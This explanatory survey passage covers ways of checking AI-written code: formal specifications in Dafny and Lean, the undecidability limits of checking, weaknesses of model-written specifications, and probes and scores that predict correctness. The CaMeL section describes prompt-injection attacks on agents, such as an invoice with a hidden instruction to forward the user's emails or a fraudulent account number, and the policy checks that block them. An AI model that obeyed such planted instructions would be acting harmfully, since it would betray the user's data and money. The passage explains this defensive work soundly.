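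The last step fails because a number equal to `first` goes into neither list. Changing `>` to `>=` fixes both the function and the proof. Amazon Web Services used such proofs, written in Dafny, to verify its authorization engine, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026).

### Soundness and undecidability

A checker is sound if it accepts a program only when the program satisfies the specification. Running examples is not sound, since the faulty sorting function can pass. A sound checker may still reject correct programs. In an example from Silva and colleagues, Dafny had established that two lists had the same length and matched at every position, but did not infer that the lists were equal until someone added a few lines of hints.

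A failed proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong, because a solver can fail to verify a correct program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct program that computes the number of cells in a diamond shape as 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that defined the number recursively, as the English description did, and the solver could not prove that the recursive definition agrees with the formula.

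Engineering cannot remove this problem entirely. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to check the second program's own code. The second program would then run forever if the answer was "finishes" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

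The same limit applies to sorting. For any program P, we can write a function that first runs P and then sorts its input with the corrected code. This function sorts every list if P finishes, and never returns if P doesn't. A procedure that could always decide whether a function sorts could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends the argument to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

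The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but most programs people write are much easier to check than the hard cases. Chakraborty and colleagues say that the formulas their system sends to its solver are undecidable in general, but that the solver still proves many of them. When the solver fails, a programmer can break the proof into smaller steps.

### What the specification leaves out

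Suppose the specification for the sorting function requires only that the output be in order. Dafny could prove that the faulty version satisfies it. It could also prove this of a function that returns an empty list whatever the input. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but allows a list of zeros. A full specification needs two conditions, which look like this in Dafny, where `r` is the output:

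```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(xs)
```

The first line requires the output to be in order, and the second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For whole numbers, only one output satisfies both.

Silva and colleagues use this idea to call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. A specification is vacuous if no input meets the precondition, in which case every program satisfies it. A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, requiring descending order allows only one output even when the function should sort in ascending order. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since a function that sorts people by age may reasonably return two people of the same age in either order.

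Their tool proves that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. One function was supposed to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

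The makers of the benchmark that contains this function had labelled the function's specification strong. They had asked a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem, and labelled each specification by which kind they had asked for. Among files with a single function, Silva and colleagues proved that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In a second benchmark, where people had checked model-written specifications by hand, about one in ten of those labelled strong was weak. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the difference between these rates doesn't measure the effect of checking by hand.

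Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers had proved correct in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers introduced a bug by disabling the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

### Specifications written by models

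A model that writes both a program and its specification could make the same mistake in both. Wang and colleagues tested a related danger with 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Three models were each given the problem in English and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification. With a good specification, the proof would fail for every wrong program.

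| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Share of passing programs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 21% |

Even with the best of the three models, about one in five of the programs that passed formal verification was wrong. The share would be lower in a collection with fewer wrong programs, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning. The verifier made no errors in these cases, because each wrong program satisfied its specification.

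Some of these specifications were too weak to expose the bug. More often, the model had described what the faulty code did instead of what the problem required, as in 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases.

Most wrong programs failed verification, but often for the wrong reason, since only about a quarter of them received a specification that was valid and matched the English problem. The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too low, because a third of its specifications were too complex for the study's method to classify. Letting the models revise their specifications after a failed proof helped overall, but GPT-5.5 got worse at judging wrong programs in later rounds. A failed proof could mean that the specification needed repair or that it had correctly exposed a bug, and GPT-5.5 didn't reliably distinguish the two cases.

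Completely empty specifications seem to be less common than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025) examined 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny and classified 52.2% as weak specifications (ones that require less than the reference specification), 44.3% as unverifiable and 3.5% as trivial. Reference specifications can also be too weak. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the specification for convolution (a way of combining two lists of numbers) fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would pass.

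Ordinary test cases can expose gaps in a specification. When Dafny checks code that calls a function, it uses only the function's specification, not its code. If the specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, Dafny can't prove that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], even when the code is correct. The failed proof points to the missing condition, that the output must be a rearrangement of the input.

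*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used tests in this way on 110 Dafny programs of moderate complexity. Weak postconditions consistently made tests fail, even when the code itself verified. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working together and repairing their mistakes, solved 98.2% of the programs, in two attempts on average. This success rate is far higher than the rates for C programs, but here the models had the tests as examples of the intended behaviour, and the verification tools and programs differed.

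### Cross-checking code, documentation and specification

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to catch a bad specification by comparing three descriptions of the same function: the code, the formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions), and the docstring (a short description in English). Clover checks each pair in both directions, for six checks in total.

Dafny performs one of the six checks by proving that the code satisfies the annotations. For each of the other five, GPT-4 tries to reconstruct one description from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares code by running both versions on five inputs, annotations by having Dafny prove that they are equivalent, and English descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing.

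Suppose the annotations for the sorting function require only that the output be in order, while the docstring describes a sorted copy of the input. GPT-4 should write annotations from the docstring that also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Dafny can't prove these equivalent to the weaker originals, so Clover rejects the function.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four altered versions of each. They weakened or changed the annotations, the docstring or the code, but made sure the code still satisfied the annotations, so Dafny alone would have accepted all 240 altered versions.

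| Material | Accepted, one attempt per check | Accepted, ten attempts per check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 45 of 60 (75%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |
| Altered versions | 0 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

With ten attempts, a check passes if any attempt succeeds, so more correct programs pass. Most of the rejected correct programs failed because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax, which newer models should make less often. The check that rebuilds annotations from the docstring rejected the most altered versions. With one attempt, it rejected all 60 versions in which only the annotations were weaker, while the check that rebuilds code from annotations rejected 26 of them.

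Clover as a whole isn't sound, because some of its checks depend on GPT-4's judgement. It accepted none of the 240 altered versions, but even if these were independent samples, the true acceptance rate could still be about 1%. The researchers also made the alterations themselves, and real mistakes may be harder to detect. Of 33 programs from an outside collection, Clover accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were incorrect. It could not handle another 17, mostly because they used helper functions. None of the six checks can detect a docstring that misdescribes what the user wanted if the code and annotations agree with it.

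### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the clearest example of trust that doesn't depend on a model's confidence. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps.

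On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They gave four reasons:

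- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines or ask Claude how sure it was. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement in print 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make this proof work.

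A Lean proof can also rest on extra assumptions, called axioms, so people checked for those too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately reached the same result and ran an independent checker, nanoda, on all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on, which reported no errors.

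The remaining risk is that the checkers themselves have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of a definition (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of a different bug.

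*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) doubts the value of independent checkers because its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, De Moura reported several such cases. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean has since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one with a formal proof of consistency, which assumes that set theory is consistent, and a Rust translation of it that guards against bugs in Lean's compiler. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A false proof would have had to get past all these checkers, so an error is very unlikely.

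For less familiar theorems, the formal statement may be less reliable than the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof, which Lean would accept. OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. An AI system has also proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but people would have to check the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that the statement depends on.

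Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a Lean proof doesn't validate the English proof it supposedly translates, because the translation may change the argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical English is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program finishes. This is a serious objection to using Lean to certify a written paper. But if a theorem's formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem without relying on the English proof.

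### How much of truth and safety can a program check?

A proof from axioms could settle the Riemann hypothesis, but not whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. A program can look that claim up in a database, but this establishes only that the claim matches the database, and there is no suitable database for most of what people ask a language model. A program also can't prove that an output meets LaMDA's safety objectives, because nobody has a formal definition of unjust treatment.

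Some limits on an agent's actions are easier to formalise. A program can check a rule such as "send money only to accounts the user has named" by comparing the recipient with a list. Amazon Web Services has a language called Cedar for rules about who may do what. According to Lean's website, Amazon writes a model of Cedar in Lean, proves security properties of the model, and then tests whether the production code behaves the same way as the model on many inputs. The proof applies to the model, so the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

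CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses enforced rules to protect agents from prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or web page. One model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any of this material. A second model, which can't take actions, extracts information from the material as the program runs. An ordinary interpreter tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break a policy.

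Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. The instruction can't add a forwarding step, because the program already exists. If the invoice gives a fraudulent account number, the policy can block the payment because the number came from an untrusted document. The interpreter and the policy provide this protection, so neither model has to recognise the attack. The second model can still extract false information, and CaMeL doesn't check whether the information reported to the user is true.

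*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL independently. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks, a drop the paper calls a "utility collapse". With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. Separating the two models was therefore not enough to stop attacks without the policy checks.

CaMeL is less useful than an ordinary agent partly because its first model has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen, while an ordinary agent can look at the output before deciding what to do with it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL reached reasonable usefulness only after the researchers added a description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

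In other requests, the user's instructions can't be cleanly separated from the material. In one test, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's first model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which again gave an attacker control. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems had trouble with nearly the same few cases, including one where a document directs a payment. A rule about where information came from can block or allow that payment, but it can't determine whether the user wanted it.

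## Can the correctness of code be predicted without running it?

Checking a program requires a specification and often a sandbox for running unreviewed code. A probe or a confidence score needs neither once set up. Researchers can also evaluate these predictions more objectively for code than for most text, because they can run the programs afterwards and see which ones work.

In most of this research, "correct" means that a program passes every test in a benchmark's test suite. A classifier's accuracy is therefore how often it agrees with the tests, and weak test suites pass some faulty programs. Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass, and 6 of those contain a bug that the tests miss. A classifier that recognised every faulty program would score 94%, less than the 100% scored by one that predicted every test result.

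### OPENIA

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPENIA, one of the first probes for code correctness. OPENIA feeds the last layer's activation at the last token of the model's reply into a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. The researchers tested it on five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, each of which wrote ten solutions per problem. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short standalone problems, and from DevEval, which requires functions that fit into existing software projects.

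OPENIA was 73% to 79% accurate when trained on one part of a standalone benchmark and tested on other problems from it. When trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, it was 56% to 69% accurate. For two of the five models, this was worse than calling every program correct. Magicoder's HumanEval programs passed 73% of the time, for example, but OPENIA classified only 56% of them correctly. Bui and colleagues partly attribute the drop in accuracy to the benchmarks' different prompt templates, since activations also reflect how a prompt is worded.

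OPENIA usually beat classifiers that saw only the finished code. It also beat most of the models' judgements of their own programs, but some of those judgements contained no information. Code Llama 13B was 41% accurate on HumanEval, the score it would have got by always answering "correct", and Magicoder was 27% accurate, the score it would have got by always answering "incorrect". Villuri and colleagues found the same behaviour on logic questions, where moving the decision threshold recovered much of the signal. It would therefore have been fairer to compare OPENIA with the margin between each model's logits for the two answers.

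A separate reasoning model, o4-mini, predicted whether the HumanEval programs were correct just by reading them, with 93% to 97% accuracy. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so o4-mini had probably seen its problems before. On code for existing projects, where o4-mini could not see the projects' other files, it did worse than OPENIA for four of the five models.

| Model that wrote the code | OPENIA | o4-mini | Always answering "incorrect" |
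|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Code Llama 7B | 81% | 73% | 80% |
| Code Llama 13B | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| Magicoder 7B | 77% | 70% | 76% |

The last column is the share of wrong programs in the whole collection, which may differ a little from the share in the test data. OPENIA's accuracy is high here mainly because most of the programs were wrong. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a better measure of how much OPENIA detected. Its average over both classes, weighted by class size, was 0.73 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, compared with about 0.64 for always answering "incorrect".

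### Learning where to read

The best layer and token for predicting correctness differ between models. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, therefore train a probe, AutoProbe, that learns how much weight to give each activation. It takes activations from regularly spaced layers at the first and last tokens of both the reply and the code. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation, and a softmax turns these sums into importance weights that add up to 1. AutoProbe then multiplies each activation by its importance weight, combines the results into one list and passes that to a classifier. Training adjusts the importance weights and the classifier together.

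In one example, three models had to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. All three wrote nearly the same function, which checks for a sum of two squares instead. OPENIA rejected one version and accepted the other two, while AutoProbe rejected all three. OPENIA read the activation at the last token, which was "correctly" in one reply and "False" in the others.

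Averaged across six models, AutoProbe was slightly more accurate than OPENIA, at about 67% compared with 64% on standalone code and 82% compared with 80% on project code. Always answering "incorrect" would also have scored about 82% on project code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) found no consistent benefit from elaborate ways of selecting tokens. Probes on a single token did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

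AutoProbe predicted whether code was secure with 82% to 91% accuracy, compared with 50% to 69% for o4-mini. But the labels came from two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, and only AutoProbe had been trained on those labels. Both analysers examine code without running it, so a developer who wants their results can use them directly.

### Token probability and stated confidence

The probability a model gives to its own code is an alternative to a probe. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) averaged this probability over all the tokens in each program. The average was typically above 0.90 for both passing and failing programs, and on one benchmark the two groups differed by only 0.007 to 0.012. Averaging can hide a bug that is a single token. If a model gives 99 tokens a probability of 0.95 and the faulty one 0.50, the faulty token lowers the average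 by less than 0.005.

Token probability is an even worse guide to security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found a calibration error of about 0.80 when it treated token probability as the chance that code was secure. The errors were nearly all overestimates.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared such scores with scores based on a direction in the activations. They paired each benchmark's reference solution with a failing program that another model had written for the same task. For each pair, they subtracted one program's last-token activation from the other's, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which these differences varied most. They scored each program by its position along that direction.

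In the main test, a model had to pick the reference solution from four programs, three of which were failed attempts by other models. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The table shows results on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use libraries such as numpy and pandas. For the last two columns, each model instead had to pick a working program from ten it had written itself.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | P(True) | Probe | Own programs, random pick | Own programs, probe's pick |
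|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.7% | 28.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 50.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 6.4% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

The probe looks far better than the other scores in the main test, but it does worse than a random pick for all four models when they judge their own programs. Few of these tasks had any working program, so each difference reflects only a handful of tasks.

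The token probabilities suggest an explanation. Choosing programs by these probabilities found the right one only 5% of the time, a fifth as often as guessing would. In the main test, the correct program was always the benchmark's own solution and the wrong ones always came from language models. Language models probably assign higher probability to code written by other language models. A probe could therefore have done well by detecting whether a language model wrote a program. This cue disappears when one model writes all the candidates.

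The probe did better on HumanEval. Its first choice among Qwen's own programs worked on 85.1% of problems, compared with 80.2% for token probability and 64.5% for a random pick. For OpenCoder, the probe's first choice worked on 63.6% of problems, fewer than the 76.9% for a random pick. Computing the direction from five synthetic tasks instead raised the probe's result for OpenCoder to 80.2%.

### Testing 576 configurations

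Across models and benchmarks, the best accuracy of this method in the four-program test ranged from 41% to 63%. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much this depended on the way the researchers had set it up. They used the same four models and the same task of picking the correct program from four. They varied:

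- the way of computing the direction (PCA or difference of means);
- the activation (the last token's, or the average over the program);
- the prompt used to find the direction (three versions);
- the prompt used to score programs (two versions);
- the source of the training pairs (the test benchmark itself, an easier benchmark called MBPP+, or synthetic tasks).

With two test benchmarks and four models, this makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 576 configurations.

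Difference of means generally beat PCA on both benchmarks, and no other choice had the same winner on both. PCA can pick the wrong direction. Suppose the activations in two pairs differ, correct minus incorrect, by (1, 4) and (1, −4), where the first number reflects correctness and the second reflects length. Difference of means gives (1, 0), the direction of correctness. PCA first subtracts this average, which leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), and then picks (0, 1), the direction of length.

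The best place to read the activations depended on the benchmark. These are the ranges across the four models for difference of means with a neutral prompt, which contains only the task and the program:

| Activation | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |
| Average over the program | 71–77% | 50–64% |

So the method can do much better than 63%, but someone who chose the settings on one benchmark would lose much of the gain on the other. The best prompt also varied. On HumanEval, Qwen scored highest, at 79%, when the prompt used to find the direction mentioned correctness and the scoring prompt did not, but Mistral scored 46% with the same settings.

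The source of the training pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench. The configuration that scored 71% to 77% there scored between 16% and 28%, about the same as guessing, when the pairs came from synthetic tasks. Using such a probe therefore requires labelled programs much like the ones it will judge, and labelling those programs requires tests.

### What differs besides the bug?

One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. With shortened names, the two programs that Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues use as an example look like this:

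```
def wrong(nums):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(nums), 2):
        if nums[i] % 2 != 0:
            total += nums[i]
    return total

def right(nums):
    return sum([n for k, n in enumerate(nums)
                if k % 2 == 0 and n % 2 == 1])
```

Python counts positions from 0. For [5, 2, 3, 7], the correct program adds the 5 at position 0 and the 3 at position 2, which gives 8. The faulty program starts at position 1, skips the 2 because it is even, and returns 7. Changing `range(1` to `range(0` would fix it.

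The programs also differ in ways unrelated to the bug. One uses a loop and a running total, while the other is a single expression. They test for odd numbers differently, and the original versions have different variable names. A direction computed from many such pairs will include any of these differences that correlate with correctness, such as compactness if the reference solutions tend to be compact.

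Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tried to remove these distractions by making each faulty program from the correct one. They applied small edits, such as replacing `==` with `!=` or deleting a statement, and kept the edited programs that failed the tests. In a second version, they added faulty programs that a Qwen model had rewritten in a different style while keeping the bug. The table shows averages for difference of means.

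| Training pairs | BigCodeBench, new edited pairs | BigCodeBench, one of four | HumanEval, new edited pairs | HumanEval, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and independent failed attempt | not tested | 56.7% | not tested | 52.8% |
| Differing only in the bug | 83.3% | 19.6% | 71.6% | 47.6% |
| With rewritten faulty programs added | 81.7% | 19.0% | 71.1% | 48.5% |

The cleaner pairs made the probe worse at choosing between independent programs, especially on BigCodeBench. Part of the drop there came from choosing the wrong layer, but choosing the layer with BigCodeBench's own programs raised the accuracy only to 32.9%. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging an independent attempt. An edit may leave odd-looking code, such as a variable that is computed but never used, while a model's own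 mistakes usually look natural.

The result also fits the idea that the original probe relied partly on who wrote each program, because pairs made from a single program contain no such cue. But adding the rewritten programs didn't help, which counts against this idea, because a language model wrote them and they should have brought some of the cue back. The researchers acknowledge that the edited bugs may simply be too unlike real ones.

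### Hard problems or faulty programs?

A probe can also predict failure by detecting that a problem is hard. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, it predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the activations left 0.842. The probe can't have detected a bug, because the model hadn't written any code yet. Klassert's 0.90 came from different models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the information a probe uses from finished code was already available from the prompt.

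Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this advantage. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, mainly for diffusion language models, which revise many positions of a text at once. For DiffuCoder, tested on only 19 problems, a probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and a measure of the model's certainty about each token had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token after another, the probe scored 0.677 and token probability 0.703. Token probability is therefore a reasonable way to choose between one model's attempts at a problem, even though it failed badly on programs by different authors.

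Difficulty matters even more for coding agents, which take many steps to fix a problem in real software. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that predictors that read a partial run reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models solved the same issue reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the issue's difficulty and the model's ability, reading the run added essentially nothing.

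### Ranking, stopping and reviewing

OPENIA takes only 0.6 milliseconds per program, so even a weak signal of correctness can be worth using to rank candidate programs. When Bui and colleagues used it to choose among several solutions, the share of problems that Code Llama 7B solved rose from 51% to 57% on new standalone problems and from 22% to 24% on project code.

A monitor can also use a score to stop a failing run early. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) lets the monitor abort only a fixed share of the runs that would have succeeded, and aims to catch as many failing runs as possible within that limit. It trains the monitor on pairs of runs with similar difficulty and progress, so the monitor can't do well just by detecting hard tasks.

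For a human reviewer, the location of a bug is more useful than a score for the whole program. When a program was already known to be wrong, Klassert's probe ranked a faulty line in its top three 81% of the time in the best setting. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) estimates the probability that each token needs changing, and its estimates were reasonably well calibrated.

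None of these scores shows what is wrong with a program. A wrong boundary and a missing step both count as "incorrect", but they need different repairs. A failed test at least gives the programmer an input to start from. If the odd-number function returns 7 for [5, 2, 3, 7], it has clearly used the wrong positions, while a low score from a probe would leave the programmer to find that input. Miglani and colleagues tried to repair programs by adding a probe's direction to DiffuCoder's activations as the model wrote. The model solved 14 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 without the change and 5 when they pushed in the opposite direction.

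## What is gained by combining program checks with learned predictors?

Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs, but someone has to choose those inputs and work out the correct outputs. For their 2022 system, speculyzer, Li and colleagues had the language model that wrote the programs do both, and trained a small predictor on the results. Speculyzer used OpenAI's early Codex models, so its scores are out of date, but systems that repair real software still combine model-written tests with a learned predictor.

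### How speculyzer scores a program

For each problem described in English, Codex writes 100 candidate programs. In separate prompts, without seeing those programs, it also writes two kinds of check. A test case gives an input and the expected output. A logical relation is a short function that runs the program and checks a rule, for example that the output is as long as the input. The larger Codex model wrote roughly 340 test cases and 100 relations per problem. Speculyzer runs every program against every check and then computes several numbers for each program:

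- the share of test cases it passes;
- the share of relations it passes;
- how many of the 100 programs pass and fail exactly the same checks, counted separately for test cases and relations;
- the average log-probability Codex gave to the program's tokens.

The third number is useful because separate attempts are more likely to agree on the right behaviour than on the same mistake. Speculyzer also ranks the programs on these measures and adds the ranks to the list. A logistic regression then turns the list, φ, into a probability:

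P(correct) = σ(θ·φ + θ₀)

Speculyzer learns the weights θ and the constant θ₀ from training problems, where each program is labeled by whether it passes the benchmark's own tests. For a new problem, it has only the checks that Codex wrote. If every program scores below a chosen threshold, the system returns nothing. Otherwise it returns the programs in order of probability, together with checks they pass.

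### The derivative example

In one of the published examples, a list of numbers stands for a polynomial, and the program has to return its derivative. The list [3, 1, 2, 4, 5] means 3 + x + 2x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴, so the answer is [1, 4, 12, 20]. The top-ranked program multiplies each number by its position and drops the first:

```
def derivative(xs):
    return [x * i for i, x in enumerate(xs) if i != 0]
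```

Speculyzer also has to choose a check to show the user. The best one is a check that the program passes and few other candidates do. Suppose 60 of the 100 programs are right, 25 forget to drop the first number and return [0, 1, 4, 12, 20], and 15 count positions wrongly and return [0, 2, 8, 15]. All 100 pass an empty check. A check that the output is one number shorter than the input lets 75 through. Only the 60 correct programs pass this one, a condensed version of the published check:

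```
out = derivative(xs)
assert len(out) + 1 == len(xs)
assert all(d == k * xs[k] for k, d in enumerate(out, start=1))
```

If every matching pair of program and check is equally likely, the probability of the chosen program given a check is 1 divided by the number of programs that pass that check. This probability is 1/60 for the last check and 1/100 for the empty one, so speculyzer shows the last check. In the published example, this check ranked first, and a randomly chosen relation was an empty function that tests nothing.

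Li and colleagues call such checks formal specifications, but speculyzer only runs them on a few inputs, which the language model also picks, and does not prove that they hold for any others. The relation above is false for the empty list, because the program correctly returns an empty list while the relation requires an output of length −1. An attempt to prove the relation would therefore have failed, but the published example runs it only on [3, 1, 2, 4, 5], where it passes.

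### Results from 2022

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest earlier system. It also has one model write both programs and test cases, but it needs no training. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs. In one problem, a program had to check whether every number in a list is below a limit. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, and a group of 30 programs that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the limit passed 226. The groups scored about 1,703 and 1,238, so CodeT chose the correct programs, while counting only passed tests would have favored the incorrect ones. Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

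The table shows how often the first choice among 100 programs from the larger Codex model was correct.

| Method of choosing | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| CodeT | 74.8% | 67.7% |
| Speculyzer | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Perfect choice | 92.1% | 84.8% |

HumanEval's problem descriptions often include worked examples, which a model can copy into its tests. When Chen and colleagues removed these examples, CodeT's score fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Li and colleagues left them in, so their score is comparable to the 74.8%, but both systems got some help from human-written tests. MBPP's descriptions contain no examples, and speculyzer's lead on that benchmark was only 2.8 points.

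The larger lead on HumanEval also depended partly on training with similar problems. When Li and colleagues trained the regression on MBPP instead, its accuracy on HumanEval dropped from 86% to 76%, about the same as CodeT's. Training on HumanEval instead of MBPP reduced accuracy on MBPP only from 70% to 68%.

Speculyzer's main purpose was to determine when to return nothing. Its precision is the share of problems it answers where its first choice is correct, and its recall is the share of solvable problems where its first choice is correct. On HumanEval's 164 problems, one threshold gave 90% precision and 90.7% recall, returning a program for about 152 problems and getting 137 right. A stricter threshold gave 100% precision and 44.4% recall, returning correct programs for about 67 problems and nothing for the rest.

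That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with a true error rate of 4% would make no mistakes on 67 problems about 6% of the time, and Li and colleagues chose the threshold using these same results. On MBPP, recall at 90% precision was only 0.43, so the system had to withhold answers on most problems to reach that precision.

The test cases contributed most of the predictive power. On HumanEval, recall at 90% precision was 0.83 with test cases alone, 0.27 with relations alone and 0.91 with the full system. With the smaller Codex model, test cases alone had slightly higher recall at that precision than the full system on both benchmarks.

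Li and colleagues also used the calibrated score to build a cascade. They sent a problem to the larger model only when the score predicted that the smaller one had failed. The cascade solved a similar number of problems with roughly half the calls to the larger model.

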